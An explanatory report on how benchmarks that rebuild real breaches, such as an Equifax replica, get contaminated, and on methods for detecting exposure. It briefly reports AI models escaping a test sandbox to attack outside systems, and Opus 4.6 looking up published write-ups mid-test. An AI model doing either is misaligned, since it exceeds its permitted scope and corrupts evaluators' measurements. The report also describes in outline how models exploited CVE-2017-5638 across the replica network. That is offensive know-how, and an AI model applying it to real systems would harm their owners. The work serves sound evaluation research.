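# Contamination in AI cyber benchmarks built from publicly documented incidents

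## How a published breach becomes a test, and how its answer can leak

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups test how well large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, can break into computer systems. An evaluator connects the model to tools that let it type commands, read the output and try again. Many of the tasks are incident-based scenarios, in which evaluators rebuild a publicly documented breach, theft or software vulnerability in a closed environment and ask the model to carry out the attack. The published account of the incident, by the victim, an investigator or a security firm, is called a postmortem.

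Postmortems are published on the public internet, where developers also gather training text. A model that saw a postmortem in training, or finds it during the test, can repeat the attack without working it out, and its score then overstates its skill. Researchers call this contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after seeing the answer key. The examiner cannot tell them apart from their scores alone.

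### Why evaluators use real incidents

A real breach shows that its attack path worked at least once, whereas an invented exercise may not work or resemble anything an attacker would meet. *ScenarioForge* (2026) covers the automatic construction of cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. It lists three problems that can arise when a language model drafts one: unavailable software, incompatible versions, and objectives that the network cannot support.

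Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built on that advantage in *PentestEval*. They collected high-impact incidents from news coverage and public reports of penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses. For each incident, they noted the software and its version, how the victim set it up, and the chain of steps the attackers used. Two certified testers then rebuilt the chains in 12 web environments and ran them to confirm that they worked.

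When the breach is a cryptocurrency theft, the amount stolen is also known. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Because the blockchain keeps its history, an evaluator can restore a contract as it stood at a chosen moment, let a model attack the copy, and measure how much it steals. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 541 incidents, in which the original attackers took about $1.1 billion. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built a similar benchmark, argue that a dollar figure is more useful to policymakers than a success rate.

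The public records used to build these tests can also leak their answers. Both smart-contract benchmarks draw on DeFiHackLabs, a community repository that holds 690 past exploits as runnable code. Anyone, including a company gathering training data, can download working attacks on the contracts in the test. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination, meaning that the documents behind a benchmark are in the training data even though the benchmark itself never leaked. Keeping the test files secret does not prevent it. They consider the problem endemic to cybersecurity because somebody must document the true answer in public before an evaluator can use it. A security firm could be an exception if it built a test from a breach it never disclosed, but researchers outside such firms seldom have that option.

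Some of the exposure is deliberate. *MiST* (2026), which describes training models specifically for security work, notes that cybersecurity benchmarks often draw their examples from the same public material as such training sets. Its filters removed about 3.78% of the candidate training samples. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes a system called CYBER-ZERO that turns published solutions to hacking challenges into full step-by-step records, including dead ends, and trains a model on them.

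A single breach can also enter the training data many times. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts work in the threat-research division of a large technology company. They pick an article about an incident, search for related ones and write a fuller report with a timeline, the attackers' techniques and suggested fixes. If other firms work the same way, deleting the original postmortem from a training set still leaves many retellings.

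### The main types of test

Some evaluators rebuild a victim's network and ask the model to work through several machines to reach whatever the attackers reached. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. Other evaluators replay thefts, as with the smart contracts above.

Many benchmarks draw on the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, each with its own number. The model must attack a server running the vulnerable software by writing an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs a version of one such benchmark, CVE-Bench. In that version, the model shows that its exploit works by causing a specified effect on the server, such as creating a particular file.

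Question sets test the defender's side. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a threat-intelligence report, which is an analyst's account of attackers and their methods, and multiple-choice questions about it. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) has the model investigate logs from simulated attacks, each copied from a real one, including a 2021 ransomware case. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 sources for 30 kinds of defensive task, including reconstructing the order of events in an attack. When the evaluator provides the report, a model gains less from having seen it in training. Questions without the report are more exposed to contamination, and Chen and colleagues object that quiz questions, such as what a given CVE number refers to, reward rote memory.

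### Hacking puzzles as a stand-in

Few studies have checked whether models solve replicas of whole breaches from memory. Most of the evidence comes from catalogued vulnerabilities and capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). A CTF is a hacking puzzle in which the player exploits a weakness in a small target, or examines files, to recover a secret string, the flag, as proof of success. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 18 testbeds for AI-driven attacks and found that 7 reused existing CTF material.

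CTFs suit the study of recall because competitors publish their solutions, called write-ups, after a competition ends. *CTFusion* (2026) notes that NYU CTF Bench, a well-known set, collects challenges from 2017 to 2023, many with public write-ups. Flags also help because they are exact strings, so a model that produces a long, arbitrary flag without solving the challenge has plainly got it from another source.

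Results on CTFs carry over only partly to rebuilt breaches. Happe and Cito note that CTFs tend to isolate one weakness or one machine, while real intruders often have to combine several minor weaknesses across a network. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) adds that a real attacker must find the vulnerable machines among harmless ones and work against live defences.

Besides these differences in skill, CTFs and breach replicas probably differ in how much a model can recall, though it is hard to say which allows more. A CTF write-up gives the steps to the flag, whereas a victim's postmortem is written for customers and regulators and may well leave out the exploit. But a famous breach has been retold many times, while an obscure puzzle may have only one write-up. A percentage measured on CTFs is therefore good evidence that recall happens, but a poor estimate of how much to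 expect on a replica.

### One breach, four levels of recall

According to the postmortem of a breach at Harrow Freight, an invented haulage company, its customer portal ran an old version of a document-sharing product. That version had a flaw, already listed in the CVE catalogue, that let anyone upload files of any type. The intruder uploaded a small program labelled as an invoice and ran it from a browser. The intruder then used a backup account's password, stored in the portal's settings file, to log in to the backup server, and from there reached the payroll database and copied the records of 40,000 drivers.

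To turn this into a scenario, an evaluator installs the same version of the product, puts a backup server and a database behind it, leaves the password in the settings file and gives the company a new name. The model is given the portal's address and told to obtain the payroll data. The evaluator plants a secret string among the records so that a program can score the attempt.

| Level | What the postmortem reveals | What a model that remembers it can skip |
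|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The upload page accepts any type of file | Searching the portal for a weakness |
| Exploit technique | A program labelled as an invoice, run from a browser | Devising and debugging the attack |
| Order of steps | Portal, settings file, backup server, payroll database | Exploring the network and choosing between leads |
| Final answer | Which records the intruder took and, if somebody later posts a solution to the test, the planted string | Carrying out the attack at all |

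Changing the company's name removes the most obvious cue, but the product, its version and the network layout stay the same, and any of them could lead a model to recall the original breach.

Remembering a published incident can raise a model's score only if the model recalls something the task does not already supply. For example, Huang and colleagues' record of the March 2023 SafeMoon theft contains the type of flaw, the faulty function ("burn"), the attack transaction, a working exploit and the attacker's profit of $8.6 million. When they ask a model to detect the flaw, they supply little more than the contract's address and the moment in its history. When they ask for an exploit, they also supply the flaw type and the function, so remembering the flaw no longer helps, though remembering the technique still does. They run the exploit and count the money it makes, so a model gets no credit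 for reciting "$8.6 million", whereas a CTF gives full credit for a remembered flag.

In a network replica, the order of the attack steps may be the most valuable thing for a model to remember. Yang and colleagues asked nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, to rank which weakness to attack next, and scored the rankings against those of human experts, with 1 for complete agreement. The models averaged 0.25, about the same as sorting the weaknesses by their standard severity ratings, which scored 0.245. Today's models are much stronger, but a model that remembers the sequence still doesn't need to make this judgement.

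### Memory, lookup and ordinary expertise

Training contamination means the task, its solution or the published account it is based on was in the model's training data. Test-time lookup means the model finds the published solution during the test, either online or in files left in the environment. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a study by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, calls it "solution contamination" when a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution. CAISI distinguishes this from training contamination because it can happen even when the task is newer than the model and so could not have been in its training data.

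Each kind of leak needs a different remedy. Cutting the internet connection stops a model from searching for the postmortem but does not affect what it remembers. Evaluators can deal with memory by choosing incidents from after the training cutoff, the date after which the developer says the training data contains little or nothing, but a model with internet access could still search for the answer. Neither precaution helps if a solution is left in a configuration file. Angulo and colleagues add that whether a model looks up the answer depends on the individual run, so benchmark makers cannot rule it out in advance for every user. They also cite a July 2026 case in which models undergoing a cyber test escaped their closed environment and broke into outside systems, so even isolation can fail.

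General security knowledge is different, and a competent attacker should have it. This includes knowing that upload pages are often poorly secured, that administrators leave passwords in settings files and that a certain CVE affects a certain product. Singer and colleagues observe that red teams, specialists who simulate attacks to test a company's defences, often chain known techniques together. Happe and Cito warn that a test restricted to recent vulnerabilities leaves out older techniques that still matter, since corporate networks often contain legacy services. A model shows the skill under test when it tries the upload page because such pages are often weak, but not when it goes to the backup server because it remembers Harrow.

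Angulo and colleagues count earlier access to information as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without using the capability that the evaluator claims to measure. The Equifax intruders used a vulnerability that had been public for two months, so a model can fairly know about it in a test of whether it can break into a badly maintained network, but knowing where Equifax kept its passwords would be contamination. In a test of whether a model can discover new vulnerabilities, knowing the CVE entry alone would spoil the result.

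Yang and colleagues argue that direct leakage is unlikely in their benchmark because they customised the environments and nobody had published the task inputs or the expert answers before the evaluation. Where a task depends on the details of a vulnerability, they give those details to every model. This is a good argument against leakage of the test files but a weaker one against derivative contamination, because the attack chains came from published incidents. The customising will still have made the tasks match those incidents less closely.

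### The question for the evidence

How much lower would the score be if nobody had ever published the account? The difference is the inflation:

inflation = observed score − score had the account never appeared

Suppose a model solves 12 of 20 rebuilt breaches and would have solved 9 without the postmortems in its training data. Its score is inflated by 3 tasks, or 15 percentage points. General knowledge doesn't add to the inflation, because the model has it in both cases. A model that can recite the Harrow postmortem might have found the upload flaw in two minutes without it, so recitation alone doesn't show how much the score is inflated.

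Nobody can directly observe the lower score a model would get without training on the postmortems, because they are already public and outside researchers generally cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. Researchers have to estimate that score, either by altering a known incident until memorized details no longer fit or by finding one that could not have been in the training data.

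## The Equifax replica and what the model recalled

In 2017 intruders stole the personal data of 148 million people from Equifax, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. Singer and colleagues modelled a network on this breach, and their replica is a good place to look for recall. Officials and journalists have described the breach many times, so accounts of it could easily be in a model's training data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also published parts of a transcript in which one of its models broke into the replica.

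### The breach and the rebuilt network

*Data Protection*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, gives a detailed chronology of the Equifax breach. The intruders got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. The flaw let outsiders run commands on a server, and a US government team warned the public about it on 8 March 2017. Two days later, unknown people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on its online dispute portal, where consumers contest errors in their credit reports. They checked that they could run commands but took nothing.

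The theft began on 13 May. The attackers searched the databases they could reach from the portal and found unencrypted usernames and passwords. They used these to get from the 3 databases behind the portal to 48 unrelated ones. Equifax noticed on 29 July.

The public accounts disagree about where the passwords were. GAO places them in a data repository that the attackers reached by querying databases. Singer and colleagues, working from a congressional staff report, place them in a file on one of the web servers and built the replica that way. A model that had memorized GAO's version would therefore start by looking in the wrong place.

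The replica belongs to MHBench, a set of 40 test networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Singer and colleagues designed ten of the networks by hand, using published attacks and common layouts, and generated the other 30 with an algorithm. They describe the Equifax replica as having the same layout, services and vulnerabilities as the original network, but it differs in several ways.

| | Equifax, 2017 | MHBench replica |
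|---|---|---|
| Way in | Struts flaw CVE-2017-5638 in the dispute portal | The same flaw on two web servers |
| Passwords | Unencrypted usernames and passwords | A plain-text settings file on one of the two web servers, chosen at random |
| Targets | 3 databases behind the portal and 48 others | 48 database machines on a second network, holding invented personal data |
| Theft | About 9,000 queries, with the data leaving in small encrypted portions | Copying files out through a web server |
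| Defenders | Security monitoring that missed the attack | None |
| Time | About 76 days | 75 minutes per attempt in Singer and colleagues' main tests |

Singer and colleagues also had to assume that the password file held only database passwords, since the public record doesn't show whether it held anything else. This makes the replica easier than the real network may have been, because every password in the file leads to a target.

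The transcript also shows that the replica's web servers display a sample Struts application instead of Equifax's portal for credit disputes. Nothing on the page suggests a credit bureau, but it does reveal which software the server runs.

### Results on the replica

In June 2025 Anthropic described an early round of its research with Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers tested six models on ten of the networks. With ordinary tools, no model completed an attack on any of them. The best result was a single file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 took from a network unrelated to Equifax.

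The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit that turns general orders, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, into working commands. With it, all six models had at least partial success on the Equifax replica. This is weak evidence that they remembered the flaw or the exploit, because Incalmo finds the flaws and takes the exploits from a library. The result does show that the models could choose a workable order of steps. Anthropic adds that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, so part of the knowledge came from the toolkit's designers.

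Singer and colleagues later tested four existing attack systems on ten networks, using newer models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most set-ups took no data. On the Equifax replica, Sonnet 4 took data from one of the 48 database servers, using a prompt the researchers had written with an expert and a command line. Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also took some data from a chain of 25 machines, each storing the password to another. That chain doesn't reproduce any particular breach, so a model could get this far without recalling a postmortem.

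Singer and colleagues suggest that these failures may have occurred because the models had not been exposed to attacks on whole networks, whereas published solutions may explain their success on CTFs. The models may not have been exposed to the test networks themselves, but the Equifax breach had been public for years. The failures on the replica are therefore better evidence that training on accounts of a breach is not enough for a model to repeat it.

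Anthropic returned to the replica in January 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave the model only a command line on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard penetration-testing tools. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for its true success rate. Without the special toolkit, the model made no meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 networks Anthropic tried.

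How much data the model took is also unclear. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Sonnet 4.5 could take "all of the (simulated) personal information". Anthropic's comparison of transcripts lists "2+ database files" for the run it describes. The two statements may refer to different runs, or the comparison may list only what its excerpt shows.

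Without the toolkit, Sonnet 3.5 took nothing from the replica, Sonnet 4 reached one database server, and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts. All three models came out years after the breach and could have learned about it in training, so the later models must have either become better at carrying out attacks or remembered the technical details more exactly.

### What Sonnet 4.5 remembered and what it had to find

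The transcript gives the clearest evidence that the model recalled a specific vulnerability. After about two minutes of scanning, Sonnet 4.5 had found a web server and recognized the Struts sample application from evidence in the task. It noted that Struts had "several critical vulnerabilities", named CVE-2017-5638 and called it "my entry point". Nobody had given it the CVE number and it did not look anything up, so it supplied the vulnerability from memory.

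The publicity around Equifax may be why the model recalled this flaw before the others in Struts. A human specialist would probably also try it first, for the same reason.

Anthropic says in its step-by-step account that the model built the exploit "from scratch", but says in its summary on the same page that the model's success involved "reproduction of a preexisting exploit". Both descriptions can be right if the model wrote the attack itself, without a ready-made tool, and other people had already published the same attack.

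The summary gives better evidence of recall. The exploit is a complex expression that manipulates the security settings of the server's Java software. According to the announcement that Schneier quotes, the model wrote it without looking it up or revising it. A person working out such an expression from an understanding of the flaw would normally make mistakes and correct them, so a correct first attempt suggests that the model remembered it, though a very skilled programmer might also manage this.

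A failed Struts exploit that Sonnet 4 wrote earlier, printed by Singer and colleagues, supports this reading. The code checks whether the server runs Windows, which a general-purpose exploit needs to do but an attack on MHBench's Linux web servers does not. Sonnet 4 seems to have been reproducing a published exploit and to have got part of it wrong. If so, some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement may come from more accurate recall of the exploit. Anthropic shortened Sonnet 4.5's exploit in the published transcript, so outsiders cannot compare it line by line with the public versions.

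The order of the steps is harder to interpret. Once inside the web server, Sonnet 4.5 read a settings file for SSH, a standard way of logging in to other machines, and found the addresses of the databases and a way to log in. It could not reach the databases directly from outside, so it sent its commands through the web server. The attackers in the real breach followed the same order, going from the web server to the passwords and then to the databases.

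But the replica allows few other sequences of steps. Singer and colleagues note that most of their networks have only one successful path. An intruder who had never heard of Equifax would also search a captured web server for passwords, and the SSH settings file is an obvious place to look. Anthropic's published excerpts show only steps that worked, so readers can't tell whether the model went straight to that file or tried other places first.

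A model could not have recalled from accounts of the breach which of the two web servers held the password file, because the researchers chose the server at random. In one run with Incalmo, Sonnet 4 took over the server without the file, could get no further from there and had to start again with the other.

The breach reports could not help with the last level, the final answer, because Singer and colleagues made up the machine names, passwords and personal records, and they count an attack as successful only if the model extracts the data. A model could know these details in advance only if MHBench's own files had leaked into its training data. This is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on planning attack paths for cyber defence exercises, says that MHBench was not publicly available at the time of its own evaluation, which used a network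 from a 2025 exercise.

### Later tests and the Colonial Pipeline network

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did better on a smaller version of the replica, which had two web servers and four databases, with a flag on each machine. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the model captured all six flags within the one-hour limit when no defender was present. A smaller model, alias2-mini, captured none.

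The researchers then added AI models to defend the machines during the attack. When one defender guarded a single web server, Opus 4.6 got in through the other server, which had the same flaw, and captured four flags. When each machine had its own defender, or one defender controlled all of them, Opus 4.6 captured none. Active defence can make a memorized attack path useless, but it also makes the task harder for an attacker without one, so the drop from six flags to zero doesn't measure recall.

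It is unclear which flaw Opus 4.6 used. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mostly name CVE-2017-9791, another Struts flaw from 2017, but in one place they also name the Equifax flaw. If the model did get in through CVE-2017-9791, it departed from the real breach at the first step. But the researchers may have mixed up the two flaws, which are similar.

Later models can also look up answers during a test. In the same study, Opus 4.6 reached 19 of 27 flags on a commercial training network, but it found published write-ups along the way, and the researchers could verify only 14 flags as legitimate. They report no such behaviour on the Equifax replica. But Singer and colleagues have since released MHBench's code, so a newer model could have seen the replica in training or find it online. They expected this problem and proposed keeping some future test networks private.

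MHBench also contains a network inspired by the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which runs a major US fuel pipeline. It has 45 machines, and the attacker's goal is to take over 15 actuators, the devices that operate physical equipment. In Anthropic's June 2025 tests, five of the six models fully or partly succeeded on it with Incalmo. Singer and colleagues later reported that Incalmo could take over all 15 targets in 12 to 18 minutes on a network they call Enterprise C, which appears to be the same one.

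None of the six models took anything from the Colonial network with ordinary tools, so the incident's fame helped no more there than it had on the Equifax replica. A remembered postmortem would also have been less useful, because Singer and colleagues combined features of the Colonial breach with those of other attacks on industrial systems. No single published account describes the route through the network.

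### Separating the flaw from the story

Sonnet 4.5 clearly recalled a famous flaw and probably recalled an exploit for it. There is no comparable evidence that it recalled how the breach unfolded. The lines Anthropic published from the run don't mention Equifax, although a model can use what it recalls without mentioning it in its output. Everything Sonnet 4.5 did after entering the web server could have come from general knowledge and what it found on the machines.

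To separate recall from skill, an evaluator could keep the Equifax network, leave the password file and databases where they were, and replace the Struts flaw with an obscure one that is equally hard to find and exploit. If the model then failed at the web server, its earlier success must have depended on knowing the famous flaw. To see whether it could still complete the later steps, the evaluator could start some attempts with the model already in control of the web server.

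The opposite test would keep the Struts flaw but put it in an unfamiliar network of similar difficulty. The passwords might be on an employee's computer and the valuable data on a mail server. A model that relied on the Equifax story would look for the wrong things after getting in, whereas a model that only remembered the flaw should do about as well as before.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues came close to running this second test. They also tested Opus 4.6 on a 30-machine MHBench network with ten web servers, ten employee computers and ten databases. By their account, the model used the Equifax flaw to enter all ten web servers. The network's layout comes from a common office design, so knowing the Equifax story would not have revealed it. Opus 4.6 still took over all ten employee computers and captured 20 of the 30 flags. It never reached the databases because it missed a service on another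 machine that would have let it reach them.

So a model can make substantial progress when it recognizes the flaw but not the incident. But this network is five times the size of the small Equifax replica and has an extra stage, so the difference between 20 of 30 flags and 6 of 6 does not measure how much knowing the incident helped.

A proper comparison would also need many more attempts than Anthropic made. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 failed all 5 attempts at a version with an obscure flaw, after succeeding in 2 of 5 with the famous one. Even if the change of flaw made no difference, two successes in ten attempts would both fall among the five with the famous flaw 22% of the time by chance.

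## Testing for exposure: text overlap, canary strings and memory probes

Transcripts seldom contain as clear a sign of recall as the CVE number that Claude Sonnet 4.5 named while attacking the Equifax replica. Researchers have therefore developed tests of exposure, which check whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most of these tests were developed on mathematics problems, code and encyclopaedia articles. The results apply only partly to recreated breaches, because accounts of the same breach exist in many wordings.

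The choice of test depends on what the tester can access. A developer can search its own training data. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can see the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). A customer of a closed model often gets only the answers.

| Method | What the tester needs | Sign of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | The training data | Training documents share long runs of words with the test material |
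| Membership inference | Token probabilities, for most versions | The model predicts the text unusually well |
| Order-permutation test | Token probabilities | The model rates the published order of the examples as more likely than shuffled orders |
| Completion probe | Only answers | The model finishes a text word for word |
| Canary string | A marker placed in the files beforehand, then only answers | The model reproduces the marker |

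### Searching the training data for matching text

An overlap search looks for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both the test material and the training data. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 in 2020, and that length is still common.

*MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, gives a typical procedure. The developers convert the benchmark's text to lower case, drop common words such as "the", and list every run of 13 consecutive words that remains. They discard stock phrases such as exam instructions, index the remaining runs, and scan the training data for matches.

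A single match may be a coincidence, so some researchers measure what share of a text matches. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, use this formula:

overlap = 13-grams of the text that occur in the training data ÷ all 13-grams of the text

A text of 112 words contains 100 overlapping 13-grams, or runs of 13 consecutive words. If 15 of them occur in the training data, the overlap is 15%. Shi, Xiang and colleagues needed texts that a model had not seen, and accepted only those with an overlap below 20%.

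Shorter runs catch more copies but also more coincidences. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searches for 8-grams and limits false matches by giving rare runs more weight and requiring a closer match for short test items. The developers scanned their data for 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which they report results. In the most affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. The paper acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased or translated items.

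That is a serious gap for postmortems. In the Harrow Freight example, the intruder "used a backup account's password, stored in the portal's settings file, to log in to the backup server". A news site might write that credentials left in a configuration file gave access to the company's backups. The two sentences reveal the same step, but they share no run of 8 words, let alone 13.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how often filters miss such rewordings. They searched published training data for the model Olmo 3, looking for items that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. They then ran several published filters on these pairs.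 No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

Text searches may detect contamination more accurately for breaches than for coding problems. Many programmers independently write code to flatten a list, whereas retellings of a breach usually share a victim's name, a product or a CVE number. A developer could find most retellings by searching for those details together, though deleting every match would also remove ordinary security teaching material.

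The developer would first have to know which incident to look for. An index built from the benchmark's own files might contain server settings and a task description but no text from the postmortem. A search could then find no matches even if the training data contained a dozen accounts of the attack.

### Membership inference from token probabilities

Outsiders who cannot search the training data can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used version called Min-K%. It is based on the idea that a model will usually assign very low probability to a few words in an unseen text, and to fewer words in a text from its training data.

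The tester feeds the text to the model and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The tester then keeps only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the text, xᵢ is its i-th token, E is the number of tokens kept, and the sum runs over those tokens only. A higher score (closer to zero) suggests that the model has seen the text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best.

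With k = 20, the tester scores a ten-token sentence from the Harrow postmortem on its two least likely tokens. If a model gives "invoice" a probability of 0.001 and "backup" a probability of 0.01, the score is about −5.8. A model that had memorized the sentence might give them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, for a score of about −1.4.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2023 Min-K% averaged 0.72 on Wikipedia articles about events. It did almost as well when ChatGPT had paraphrased the articles, so it may also work for postmortems that many writers have retold.

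But the seen articles dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later. A test could partly separate them because models predict text about older events more easily, even when it is paraphrased. Shi, Xiang and colleagues removed most of this advantage by matching seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. They tried 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best reached an AUC of 0.68. Min-K% scored 0.66 and a later refinement, Min-K%++, scored 0.56. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, some AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

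Closed models are harder to test. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K%++ needs the probabilities of every possible next token, which closed models do not provide. It adds that plain Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, which could be a problem with formulaic security advisories. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki and Kanoulas (2026) compared methods that don't need access to a model's internals. All of them had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

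Because one text gives only a weak signal, some methods add up the signals from a whole benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of these methods on 25 models and got the right verdict in only 201 of 335 cases (60%). One method compares the benchmark with similar texts the model has not seen, and it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style or content. Another generates the comparison texts instead, but 2,000 documents were too few for it to work.

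Both problems would be worse for benchmarks that recreate real breaches. MHBench has 40 networks, and few breach benchmarks could supply 2,000 documents. The obvious choice for unseen texts is postmortems of newer breaches, which involve different software and attackers, so the comparison would again fail to separate the effect of memory from the effect of date.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how quickly a small benchmark limits such a test. Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting exposure and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest share of exposed items that the test can detect is roughly

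α = 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

where m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66. With the 541 thefts in CyberChainBench, the test could detect exposure once it reached about 16% of the items. With 20 rebuilt breaches, about 84% of them would have to be exposed.

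The second figure is very rough, because Shihab and colleagues found that the formula misjudges how many items a test needs when the number is small. It still shows why a finding of "no evidence of contamination" on 20 scenarios means little. Their experiments are also relevant to retellings, because when they trained a small model on test questions, exact copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases.

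### Why the order-permutation test doesn't fit a story

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test with a controlled rate of false alarms. Benchmark questions are often published in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than shuffled versions, it has probably seen the file.

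The tester joins the questions into one long text, records its probability, and repeats this for many random shuffles. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model has never seen the file:

p = (shuffles that the model rates above the published order + 1) ÷ (all shuffles + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles scores higher than the published order, the p-value is 1/100. Smaller p-values need many more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues developed a faster version. It divides the questions into groups, compares the score of each group's published order with the average score of its shuffles, and tests whether the average difference is above zero.

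To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten planted test sets, most of about 1,000 questions. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times in the data, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

The test depends on exchangeability, meaning every order of the items is equally likely beforehand. A postmortem breaks this assumption. The Harrow intruder has to enter the portal before reading its settings file, and read the file before using the password in it. Any competent model would assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled one, even if it had never been trained on any text about Harrow. A list of incidents sorted by date has the same problem if the dates appear in the text.

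A benchmark maker could shuffle the incidents before publishing them and later test models for that order. This would detect exposure to the maker's list, but not to the postmortems. Forty networks would also be a very small sample for a method that Oren and colleagues checked on about 1,000 questions at a time.

### Asking the model to finish a text or supply a name

A completion probe needs only the model's answers. The tester gives the model the first part of a text, asks it to continue, and compares the continuation with the original. Golchin and Surdeanu published an early version in 2023. Wu and colleagues later gave a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each problem in a well-known set, and it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. It could do this for almost none of the problems that were newer than the model.

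*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested how often these memory probes go wrong, using seven models on MATH-500 and recent competition problems. When the probe gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the first 60% of each problem and looked for a close match to the rest, it flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most 8 words left but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left, because short endings are often easy to guess. Even when the probe gave 80% of the text and required an exact match, it flagged 6.2% of model–problem pairs from a 2026 competition held after all seven models had been trained.

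The probe can also miss real exposure. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek had trained further from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The new model completed only 2.6% of the problems exactly, while Wu and colleagues reported 54.6% for the original. The further training may have removed the ability to recite the problems but kept some of the benefit of having seen them. Anand regards this as a possible false negative, since nobody has shown that the benefit survived.

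He recommends giving the model at most 60% of the text, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and preferring exact matches. He also suggests running the same probe on unrelated models, because an ending that they all guess is probably predictable. In the Harrow postmortem, a model could easily guess that the intruder used a backup account's password to log in to "the backup server", but would be much less likely to guess that the payroll database held the records of 40,000 drivers.

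A completion probe tests for exact wording, so it suits a single well-known postmortem better than a breach that the model knows from many retellings. For such a breach, an evaluator could instead blank out the name of the victim or the threat actor (the group behind the attack) in an incident report and ask the model to fill it in. Correct answers would suggest that the model knows the incident, even if it cannot recite any account of it.

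The threat actor's name is an imperfect memory probe because an experienced analyst can often infer it from the malware and methods. The victim's name is harder to infer but may never have been public. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) used five articles from The DFIR Report, a site that publishes detailed accounts of intrusions. Because the site had removed each victim's identity before publication, the researchers had to invent victims and insert 131 identifying details to test whether models could redact sensitive information.

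Reports about invented victims would be a useful control for a name-masking probe, which hides the victim's name and asks the model to supply it. A model cannot remember an invented company, so if it supplies the name, something else in the report must reveal it. Vasan and colleagues inserted machine names and internal domains derived from the victim's name, and a tester would have to remove such clues. Even if the model then names a real victim, this shows only that it recognizes the incident. It might know that a report describes Equifax without remembering the exploit.

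### Canary strings and the unmarked postmortem

Benchmark makers can prepare for exposure by adding a canary string, a marker that should appear nowhere else. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, whose makers put a long random identifier in every task. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model cannot produce the right one by luck.

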